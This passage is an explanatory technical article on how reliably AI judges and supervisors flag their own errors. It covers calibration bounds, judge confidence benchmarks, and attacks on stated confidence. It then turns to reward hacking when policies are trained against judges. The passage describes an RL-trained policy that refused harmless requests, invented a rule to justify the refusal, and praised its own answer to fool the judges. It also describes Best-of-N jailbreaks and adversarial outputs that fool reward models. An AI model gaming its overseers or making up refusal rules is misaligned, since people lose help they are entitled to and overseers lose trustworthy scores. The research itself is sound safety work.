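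A low calibration error doesn't show that the right cases go to reviewers, but a bound on the Brier score does limit the number of confident errors. A wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.9 or more adds at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the sum of squared errors that the score averages. If a proof limited the Brier score to $B$, at most $B/0.81$ of all cases could be confident errors. With $B = 0.05$ and 10,000 outputs, that allows up to 617. This limit is loose compared with the 160 confident errors in the earlier example, but it would hold under every attack the proof covers.

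Emde and colleagues also train models against attacks on calibration and report that this can improve calibration. As with ACET and ALOE, this training doesn't by itself give a guarantee.

### Smoothing the score with noise

Some defences work on finished classifiers of any size. One is ROSS, the smoothing defence by Stoica and colleagues. Besides the median $m$ of an ordinary detector's scores for 25 noisy copies of an image, it uses their spread $s$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$. Let $t$ be the value of $m$ that 95% of familiar images exceed. The final score is

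$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ usually 0.05. Images with a median below $t$ just keep it. Above $t$, a stable score earns a bonus. If $t = 0.6$ and $m = 0.8$, an image with a spread of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.9, and one with a spread of 0.01 gets 1.8. The idea is that scores should fluctuate more around unfamiliar images.

The gains are large when the starting point is very bad. An earlier method called PRO, which nudges the input so as to lower its score, had an AUROC of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack on unfamiliar images, with changes of up to 8/255. ROSS reached 0.59 with the same underlying detector, a gain of almost 40 points. But it still accepted 82% of the altered images at the 95% threshold. More noise doesn't solve this, as results for another detector score on CIFAR-10 show:

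| Noise level | AUROC without attack | AUROC under the strongest attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The idea about fluctuating scores held on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On those two, the spread alone had AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.38, so the scores fluctuated less around unfamiliar images. The full method did practically no better there than the median alone.

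All the attacks in the main tables targeted the underlying score, not the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. They ran it in one setting, on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. It was weaker than the simpler attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that this is expected because, at low noise levels, the gradient of the underlying score guides the attack more precisely.

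That may be right, but it is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the simpler attack, so if an adaptive attack does worse, the attacker hasn't made use of that knowledge. ATOM's results were also nearly perfect until somebody searched from better starting points. ROSS has no certificate, so its AUROC of 0.59 is an estimate that stronger attacks can only lower.

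### Is detecting altered inputs easier than classifying them?

A supervisor that can flag uncertainty may misjudge an altered input as long as it notices that something is wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this is not much easier than classifying the input correctly. A detector that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be used to construct a classifier that is similarly robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

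Suppose a system accepts an original image $x_0$ and labels it correctly, and that for every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ it either gives the right label or raises a flag. Given an image $x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x_0$, we can then find the right label without knowing $x_0$. We search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ for one that the system accepts, and use its label. At least one such image exists, because $x_0$ is among those searched. Any accepted image we find is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x_0$, so its label is right.

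Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because it would have to search an astronomical number of images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, so robust detection at $\epsilon$ requires at least as much data as robust classification at $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr uses the link between detection and classification to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply that such a classifier is far more robust than any researchers had achieved. It is more likely that the attacks in those papers were too weak.

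The theorem leaves robust detection possible, and because the constructed classifier is so slow, a detector could still be much easier to compute than a robust classifier. The theorem also concerns altered versions of inputs that have a correct label, so it doesn't contradict the certificates for pictures that belong to no class. But it is directly relevant to flags for a supervisor's wrong verdicts. A claim that a flag catches nearly every verdict an attacker has changed deserves about as much scepticism as a claim that a supervisor resists such attacks without a flag.

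A more general limit comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that stand outside a language model and block harmful prompts or outputs. These filters have less computing power than the model and only black-box access to it. The paper shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions (roughly, that certain problems are too hard to solve in any practical amount of time), filtering can be computationally infeasible for both prompts and outputs. This rules out a general guarantee that such a filter will work on every model. The result doesn't show how often filters would fail on the models that developers actually train, and it doesn't cover supervisors that can inspect a model's internal activations.

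### There is no ball around the meaning of a text

GOOD and ProoD both start from an image and a number $\epsilon$, which together define a small ball of all the images whose pixels differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. A photo of a chimpanzee still shows a chimpanzee after its pixels change by two or three brightness levels, so every image in the ball should get the same verdict. It therefore makes sense to prove that the confidence stays low throughout the ball.

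For text, one could define a set of permitted edits and try to prove a guarantee that covers all of them. If each word in a 200-word answer had five alternatives, there would be $6^{200}$ versions, or about $10^{155}$. A method like interval bound propagation could in principle bound the supervisor's score over all of them at once, but the bound would have to be carried through many more layers than the five in ProoD's detector, growing looser as it went.

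Even a tight bound would cover the wrong set of inputs. Two proofs can contain the same mistake but share almost no wording, so a bound that covers word swaps in one doesn't cover the other. Some small edits should also change the verdict, since adding "not" to a correct proof can make it false. Tramèr's argument works with other measures of distance, including the number of edited words, but it has the same problem because it assumes that the correct label stays the same for every input within the chosen distance.

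Developers can use adversarial training on text, for instance by training a reward model on outputs that fooled it, and they can estimate error rates from labelled samples. Neither method gives a proof that covers every output a model might write.

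## Do language-model judges report low confidence when they are wrong?

Language-model judges often report low confidence when they are wrong, but not reliably when something about an answer misleads them. JEV, a cheap judge that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6, agreed with the labels on 97.8% of cases when its confidence was 1 and on 55.1% when it was below 0.6, so a confidence threshold catches most of its mistakes on ordinary material. But its confident verdicts were wrong about five times as often when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written as when the better one was. Three judges that had to check free-text answers without any source did little better than guessing, although their average confidence was above 0.9.

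### Reading a judge's confidence

JEV, a hosted service from the company TypeSafe, takes instructions and a case and returns a probability for each permitted label, without writing any text. Its confidence score is the highest of these probabilities.

Many commercial language models don't give users access to their internal probabilities, so developers ask the model to state its confidence, for instance "B, 80%". The model generates that figure as text, and it may not match the internal probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* reports that small changes to a prompt widen the gap between stated confidence and internal probabilities. When Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 and other text-writing judges, they had those judges state their confidence this way, as a probability for each label.

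A developer can also give the judge the same case several times and see how often its verdicts agree. The verbal confidence study combines samples with a common method that keeps the most frequent answer and averages the stated confidence over all samples. In its example, two samples answer B, at 80% and 90%, and a third answers A at 95%. The method returns B at 88%, so the sample that answered A raised the confidence in B. The agreement rate is only 67%, so a threshold of 80% would flag the case if applied to the agreement rate but not if applied to the average confidence.

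Repeating a case is no use if the judge always gives the same verdict. JEV didn't change a single decision in 96 repeated requests. A judge that compares two answers can see them in the opposite order instead. If $p_1(x, y)$ is the probability that it gives to the answer shown first when the order is $x, y$, the averaged confidence in answer A is

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\,\big].$$

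Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.96 when A comes first and 0.70 when B comes first. The average is 0.83, which falls below a flagging threshold of 0.9 even though the first call alone would have passed.

Judging each pair in both orders adds more to the confidence score for some judges than for others. Reversing the order of 1,850 pairs changed 95 of JEV's verdicts, but its original confidence was already below 0.9 for 92 of them. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Averaging over the two orders raised the AUROC for detecting Gemini's errors from its confidence from 0.82 to 0.91.

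### JEV and sixteen other judges

Li and colleagues compared JEV with fourteen text-writing language models and two reward models, which score or rank answers for use in training. There were 5,172 basic judgments:

- 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.
- 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the subjects include maths, code and logic.
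- 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, which the judge had to check against supplied evidence.
- 322 smaller tests, mostly easy ones, such as whether a final answer matches a reference.

On the first three sets, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 77% of cases. Li and colleagues compared the two judges on either side of that threshold:

| | Confidence 0.9 or more | Confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
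| Cases | 3,744 | 1,106 |
| JEV correct | 94.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 correct | 94.4% | 75.0% |

GPT-6 did better than JEV only on the cases where JEV was unsure, which is what a developer wants from an uncertainty flag. Sending GPT-6 the cases where JEV was confident would have cost money without improving the results.

The stricter test was the one on 1,610 pairs, in which the combined system escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. The researchers had fixed its threshold of 0.9 beforehand on 96 other labelled pairs, and JEV judged each pair in both orders. The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. JEV was wrong on about 9% of the 1,610 pairs, so roughly 22 errors went through without a flag, or 2% of the accepted verdicts. (The 95% interval for the gain over GPT-6 runs from 0.2 to 1.7 points.)

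The system improved on GPT-6 because JEV, a cheap and less accurate judge, was confidently right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. The gain came from RewardBench, where the system was 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6. On JudgeBench it was 0.7 points less accurate, which is within sampling error, even though it escalated 65% of the pairs.

The researchers also ran the system live on 570 pairs from two new sources that they expected to be hard for JEV. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of them and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The researchers had used 100 labelled pairs from each source to set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. With these thresholds, the system escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's 90.2%. A weak supervisor can therefore be a safe first stage if it is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong, although escalating this many pairs saves less money.

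The threshold has to suit the difficulty of the pairs being judged. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, was the stronger judge, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7. The system then did 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, because only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench pairs made a low threshold look safe.

### Errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more

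Average results can hide how a judge behaves when it is wrong. The next table shows how many errors each judge made when it saw every pair once, and how many of those errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. Some counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Judge | Errors on 1,500 RewardBench pairs | Of these, confident | Errors on 350 JudgeBench pairs | Of these, confident |
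|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 113 | 24 (21%) | 75 | 9 (12%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 113 | 46 (41%) | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 45 (53%) | 44 | 30 (68%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the seventeen judges on RewardBench, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 for escalation would have missed more than half of its errors there and two thirds on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a supervisor by RewardBench accuracy would have picked one of the worse judges in this table for escalation.

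JEV's low percentages partly reflect how often it was unsure. Its confidence reached 0.9 on only 138 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, while GPT-6's did on about 300. When JEV was confident on JudgeBench, it was wrong 6.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for GPT-6. JEV returns label probabilities, while the other two judges state their scores as text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the researchers obtained the scores.

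Some apparent errors were correct verdicts on mislabeled cases. On HaluEval, GPT-6 disagreed with the label in 296 of its 2,883 confident verdicts. A member of the research team rechecked the disputed answers in a sample of 240, without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. In that sample, 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors were still errors after the recheck, as were 10 of JEV's 30. The labels were much more reliable on JudgeBench. Of the 69 pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, the human reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

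Temperature scaling wasn't a general fix. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the three datasets. The temperatures ranged from 0.65, which makes JEV more confident, to 4.45, which makes it much less confident. On new cases from the same datasets, the scaled probabilities fitted the labels better on HaluEval and worse on the other two.

### Elaborate wrong answers

Each question in the RM-Bench test set has a better and a worse answer, and each answer is written in three styles, from plain to elaborate, without changing its content. Li and colleagues used 500 questions to compare JEV's verdicts when the better answer was more elaborate, when the styles matched, and when the worse answer was more elaborate.

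JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% when the answers' styles matched to 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The gap between the two judges was widest on maths and code, at more than 20 points.

Escalating uncertain cases can compensate for a fall in accuracy if confidence falls too, but JEV's confidence didn't fall enough. Among its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.87 to 0.76.

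Most of these errors were made with confidence just above the threshold. When the worse answer was more elaborate and JEV's confidence was between 0.9 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs, or 17%. At 0.99 or more, it was wrong on 5 of 354. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have brought the combined system level with GPT-6, but 76% of the pairs would have been escalated. The developer would also have to know that the threshold needed raising, and 0.9 would look safe on a calibration sample in which good answers are usually the polished ones.

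A supervised model can freely vary its style without improving the content. But nobody wrote these answers to fool JEV in particular or searched for the wording that would mislead it most. The 7.9% is the effect of one fixed difference in style, so such a search might produce a larger effect.

### Answers with nothing to check against

The clearest failure came on longer prose. Li and colleagues gave JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 two samples from HaluEval and compared their verdicts with the dataset's labels for made-up claims. The first sample was 400 summaries with their source documents, and all three judges agreed with about 69% of its labels. The second was 200 general answers that people had labelled, with no source to check them against.

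| Judge | Agreement with labels, no source | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

The general answers were split evenly between the two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 for detecting its errors, which is about chance, so no confidence threshold could have helped. The Brier score, summed over both labels, was about 0.82 for both JEV and GPT-5.4. Lower is better, and a judge that always gave each label a probability of one half would have scored 0.5.

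This result calls for caution because the sample is small and the human check of disputed labels didn't cover it, so bad labels may account for some of the disagreement. The two samples also differ in content and in where their labels came from, as well as in whether a source was available. Still, bad labels wouldn't make a judge's confidence appropriate if the text alone couldn't settle the question. A judge without the facts should have given many of these answers a score near one half.

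These results can't be explained from JEV's inner workings, because TypeSafe hasn't published the model's size, training data or training method. Li and colleagues can't rule out that JEV saw some of the test cases in training, which would inflate its results. At least one independent comparison supports the favourable part of these results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that JEV's confidence helped to rank its errors on most of the test sets with graded ratings, although other language models also made nearly all of its most confident mistakes.

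### Changing the prompt to change the stated confidence

An attack produces a confident error when it makes a judge's verdict wrong but leaves its confidence high. An attack that lowers the judge's confidence takes up some of a reviewer's time instead. Experiments often report the two effects together, so it helps to separate them.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tested attacks designed to lower a model's stated confidence. The models answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions on medicine, general knowledge and common misconceptions, rather than judging other models' outputs. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old and weak, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The attacker saw only the model's written output, and repeatedly altered words or spelling in the question while trying to preserve its meaning.

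One attack replaced, swapped or removed words to lower the stated confidence. It succeeded on 42.5% of questions, with an average drop of 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right, and it changed answers more easily than it lowered confidence. Some edits may have changed the question's meaning, in which case a new answer could be reasonable. On GPT-4o, the same attack lowered confidence by 4.8 points on average and changed 13.3% of the answers that had been right.

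Confidence fell further when the researchers searched for a phrase that could be added to the model's standing instructions and reused on many questions. In the worst case, average confidence fell by 29.5 points. Two common defences, rewording prompts and randomly disturbing them, often also changed the model's confidence on prompts that had not been attacked. A filter for unnatural text missed most of the added phrases. A supervisor under this attack would send many more cases to people, which could overload the reviewers, but the increase would be visible.

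The study's results on attacks that did not target confidence are more troubling for an uncertainty flag. The researchers compared film-review sentences with versions that other researchers had altered to make models misclassify them. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. They also removed words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of a question was gone.

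The models rarely stated low confidence, which may explain both results. If a model writes "90%" after almost every answer, the figure carries little information about whether the answer is right. The study didn't test attacks that raise confidence, and suggests that they would have less room to raise it because it is already high. That is true, but it doesn't reassure anyone who relies on a confidence threshold, because an attacker only has to make such a model wrong to get a confident error.

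### Safety judges on the outputs of attacked models

Researchers who attack a model to make it produce harmful content often generate thousands of outputs and use an automatic safety judge to count the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts with human labels.

The researchers ran four attacks, along with plain harmful requests, on four open models. They kept only the outputs that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful, and hired labellers to rate 6,642 of them. The labellers rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. In a spot check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether an output was harmful.

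They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. For example, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the larger Gemma-27B's.

A badly placed threshold can make informative scores look useless, so the researchers also measured AUROC, the probability that a harmful output gets a higher harm score than a harmless one. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Neither moving the threshold nor escalating borderline scores can fix that. If harmful and harmless outputs get similar ranges of scores, verdicts are right about half the time whether they are far from the threshold or close to it.

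The study measured harm scores, not stated confidence, so this last step is an inference. It cites an earlier evaluation that measured safety judges' confidence directly. Those judges were overconfident, and their calibration got worse on outputs from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Disagreement between judges wasn't a reliable warning sign of error either. On several kinds of harmful request, the four judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong according to the human labels.

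The coin-flip figure doesn't measure the accuracy of safety judges in general. StrongREJECT had already labelled every output in the sample harmful, which removed the easy refusals that any judge would get right. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how much harmful content StrongREJECT missed, and missing harmful content is the error a supervisor most needs to avoid. The judges were also specialised safety models, mostly quite small, rather than systems like GPT-6.

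One of the attacks, Best-of-N, can select for a judge's errors even without any training. It tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps an output that the judge calls harmful. With that many attempts, it will eventually find a harmless output that the judge misrates. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed.

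## Does training a model against an AI judge produce outputs the judge misrates?

Training a model against an AI judge often produces outputs that the judge overrates, even when nobody intends it. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse ordinary writing requests in a way that three judges rewarded, including one not used in its training. Most such experiments count the judge's wrong verdicts but don't record its confidence. But when the reward is a probability or an average over possible scores, training also raises the judge's confidence.

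### Selection without intent

Suppose that a model writes 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and that a program releases the one the judge scores highest. Suppose also that 1% of the model's answers are bad but score higher than any good answer. The chance that the 100 candidates include none of these bad answers is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the program releases a bad answer for about 63% of prompts.

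| Candidates per prompt | Prompts that get a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The model and the judge are the same in every row. Only the amount of selection changes.

The result depends on the bad answers getting the highest scores. If 9% of the model's answers were good and tied with the bad ones for the top score, only about one released answer in ten would be bad. If the judge gave bad answers 0.6 and good ones 0.9, picking the best of 100 would remove nearly all the bad ones. Selection therefore removes errors the judge makes with low confidence and keeps those it makes with high confidence, which an uncertainty flag misses.

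Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the model. In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances the two is

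$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the bad 1% of outputs receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.6, the bad outputs grow from 1% to 36% of the policy's outputs with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 97% with $\beta = 0.05$.

An optimiser can learn to exploit a judge without being told to fool it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent by trial and error. The judge was sensitive to certain wording. Nothing in the system's history pointed the optimiser towards that weakness, but it found it because imitating the wording was an easier way to score than doing the task more precisely. The agent's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked just like a real improvement on the scoreboard.

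However, training can only reinforce outputs that the policy tries. If a policy would write a certain misrated output once in a billion attempts, that output will probably never come up in training, unless outputs partway towards it also score well. The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach, so answering the question requires experiments.

### What happens when the judge reasons first

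Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study whose design later researchers have largely kept. They trained policies on a reward model's scores, then rescored the outputs with a gold judge, a more trusted judge that stands in for true quality. Typically, the training reward keeps rising while the gold judge's score rises and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

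Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the design to language-model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which most had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

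Policies trained against judges that didn't reason soon got close to the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. When policies were trained against judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, their scores from the gold judge rose along with the training reward.

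How well a judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand didn't predict which of these would happen. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with marking guidelines from the gold judge | 89.7 | fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | fell |
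| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose |

Reasoning judges did not solve the problem, though a developer who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that they had. The gold judge's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When the researchers read the outputs of one of the best-scoring policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge too. In all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected, the policy declined a harmless request, invented a rule that supposedly required the refusal, and praised its own response.

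The gold judge's instructions already included a check for outputs designed to get a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but the gold judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used to train the policy. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model compares two systems' answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing against a baseline answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

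This evidence is limited because it comes from one policy, and the policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so the win rate may not carry over to current judges. The experiment still undermines the usual practice of measuring overoptimisation with a gold judge, because a gold judge can only expose errors that it doesn't share with the training judge. Here the two judges shared the crucial error, and people found the problem by reading the outputs.

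### How the reward selects for confidence

Liu and colleagues didn't use the judge's single most likely score as the reward. To get a finer signal, they used the expected score

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $x$. This choice has a consequence for confidence. Whatever probability isn't on 9 can be on 8 at best, so

$$s \le 9\,p(9) + 8\,\big(1 - p(9)\big) = 8 + p(9), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p(9) \ge s - 8.$$

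An output with an expected score of 8.8 must have at least 80% of the judge's probability on 9, and one with 8.95 must have at least 95%. If the reward had been the most likely score instead, an output with 51% on 9 would have received the same reward as one with 99%. With the expected score, any increase in the probability on 9 raises the reward, so training selects for outputs that make the judge both give a 9 and give it with high confidence.

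This follows from the reward formula. Liu and colleagues did not measure it, since they report scores and agreement rates, not the judges' confidence. A reasoning judge also writes its reasoning with some randomness before it gives a score, so $p(x)$ holds only for that piece of reasoning. On another run, the judge might reason differently and assign an equally high probability to a 4. The inequality still holds for averages over many runs, so if an output's expected score averages 8.8, $p(9)$ averages at least 0.8. But a developer who ran the judge several times on each output might notice an occasional low score that the probability from a single run does not reflect.

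### Confidence during training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, comes closest to measuring the effect. The reward in these experiments was the judge's own probability that an answer was correct, calibrated on the policy's answers before training started. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models solving GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang fixed a threshold for each pairing of judge and policy, at the level that 80% of correct answers reached before training, and then tracked how many wrong answers reached it. Some of the twelve pairings were:

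| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers above the threshold, before training | Same, in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy on new problems, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61%, 61% |

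Across all twelve pairings, the share of wrong answers above the threshold started between 16% and 56% and ended between 47% and 99%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training misjudged fewer answers after it.

A developer who calibrates a supervisor on last month's policy is in a similar situation. The 3B judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at least 42% of the answers it accepted were wrong before training and at least 72% afterwards. A system that escalated everything the judge didn't accept would have sent people 43% of the answers before training and only 9% afterwards.

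The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions. In one example from the 1.5B policy, every step is right except the last sum, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. The 7B judge gave this answer a probability of 0.82.

That probability also shows why these figures don't settle whether training produces confident errors. Wang chose the threshold to let most correct answers pass, not to mark high confidence, and a system that escalated everything below 0.9 would have flagged this answer. The experiment shows that many more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold during training, but it doesn't measure how many would pass a strict one. The models are also very small, and some of the judges were poor even before training.

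The judge explains only part of the flat accuracy. When Wang replaced the judge with the correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points, an improvement it had missed when trained against the judge. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so the judge doesn't explain why that policy failed to improve, though it does explain the falls to 9% and 25%.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

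Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much better result. Their judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that returns a probability for each permitted answer. They asked it every question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and calibrated them on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then used the judge's probability as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics problems.

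The policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard test. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave almost no gain. On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same model but took its confidence from the ordinary softmax. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed stable.

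So training against a judge doesn't always ruin its calibration, and the method of reading its confidence matters. But this run lasted only 100 steps. In two of Wang's pairings with a 7B judge, training took about 90 and 190 steps to turn half of the wrong answers the judge had rejected into ones it accepted. The Llama policy that misled gpt-oss-120b needed at least 700 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

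The judge did worse when the policy was trained only on problems the policy mostly failed at the start. On those problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. This shows the judge becoming overconfident where the policy is weakest, which is also where most of the wrong answers are. It doesn't show how many errors were confident, because an average of 0.28 is far below any sensible threshold for accepting an answer.

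Good average calibration also doesn't rule out confident errors among the other problems. The judge's Brier score during training was 0.077, so by the bound $B/0.81$ given earlier, up to 9.5% of the answers could have been confident errors. The true share is probably much lower, but it would be worth reporting.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Ordinary training finds a judge's errors as a by-product. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for them on purpose, with a method called Adv-RM. They wanted a policy that writes bad outputs to which a target reward model $R_1$ gives high scores. Because they had no automatic measure of "bad", they used low scores from another reward model, $R_2$, in its place. For a prompt $x$ and output $y$, the policy's reward was

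$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough to make any output that scores below that average a bad choice for the policy. Above that average, the reward increases with the gap between the two models' scores, with a weight $\lambda$ greater than 1 on getting a low score from $R_2$.

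The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model under attack rated the policy's output above an ordinary answer and the evaluator rated it below. For comparison, they gave a policy three times the usual amount of ordinary training and counted how often its outputs met the same test.

| Target reward model | Prolonged ordinary training, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
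|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 82% |

The human figures come from about 50 outputs per method. Each target had different weaknesses, and attacks on one mostly failed on the others. In the middle row, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B, a language model acting as a judge, confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial outputs may also fool language-model evaluators. This happened to the gold judge in the experiment on reasoning judges.

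A reward model outputs scores rather than probabilities, but developers can convert the gap between two scores into a probability, just as the softmax does with the gap between two logits. A reward model that scores a bad answer 2.2 points above a better one prefers it with 90% confidence, and a larger gap means higher confidence. An attack that raises $R_1$ therefore raises confidence in the wrong preference. However, the success rates in the table count every wrong preference, including those with a small gap.

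### Disagreement as a warning sign

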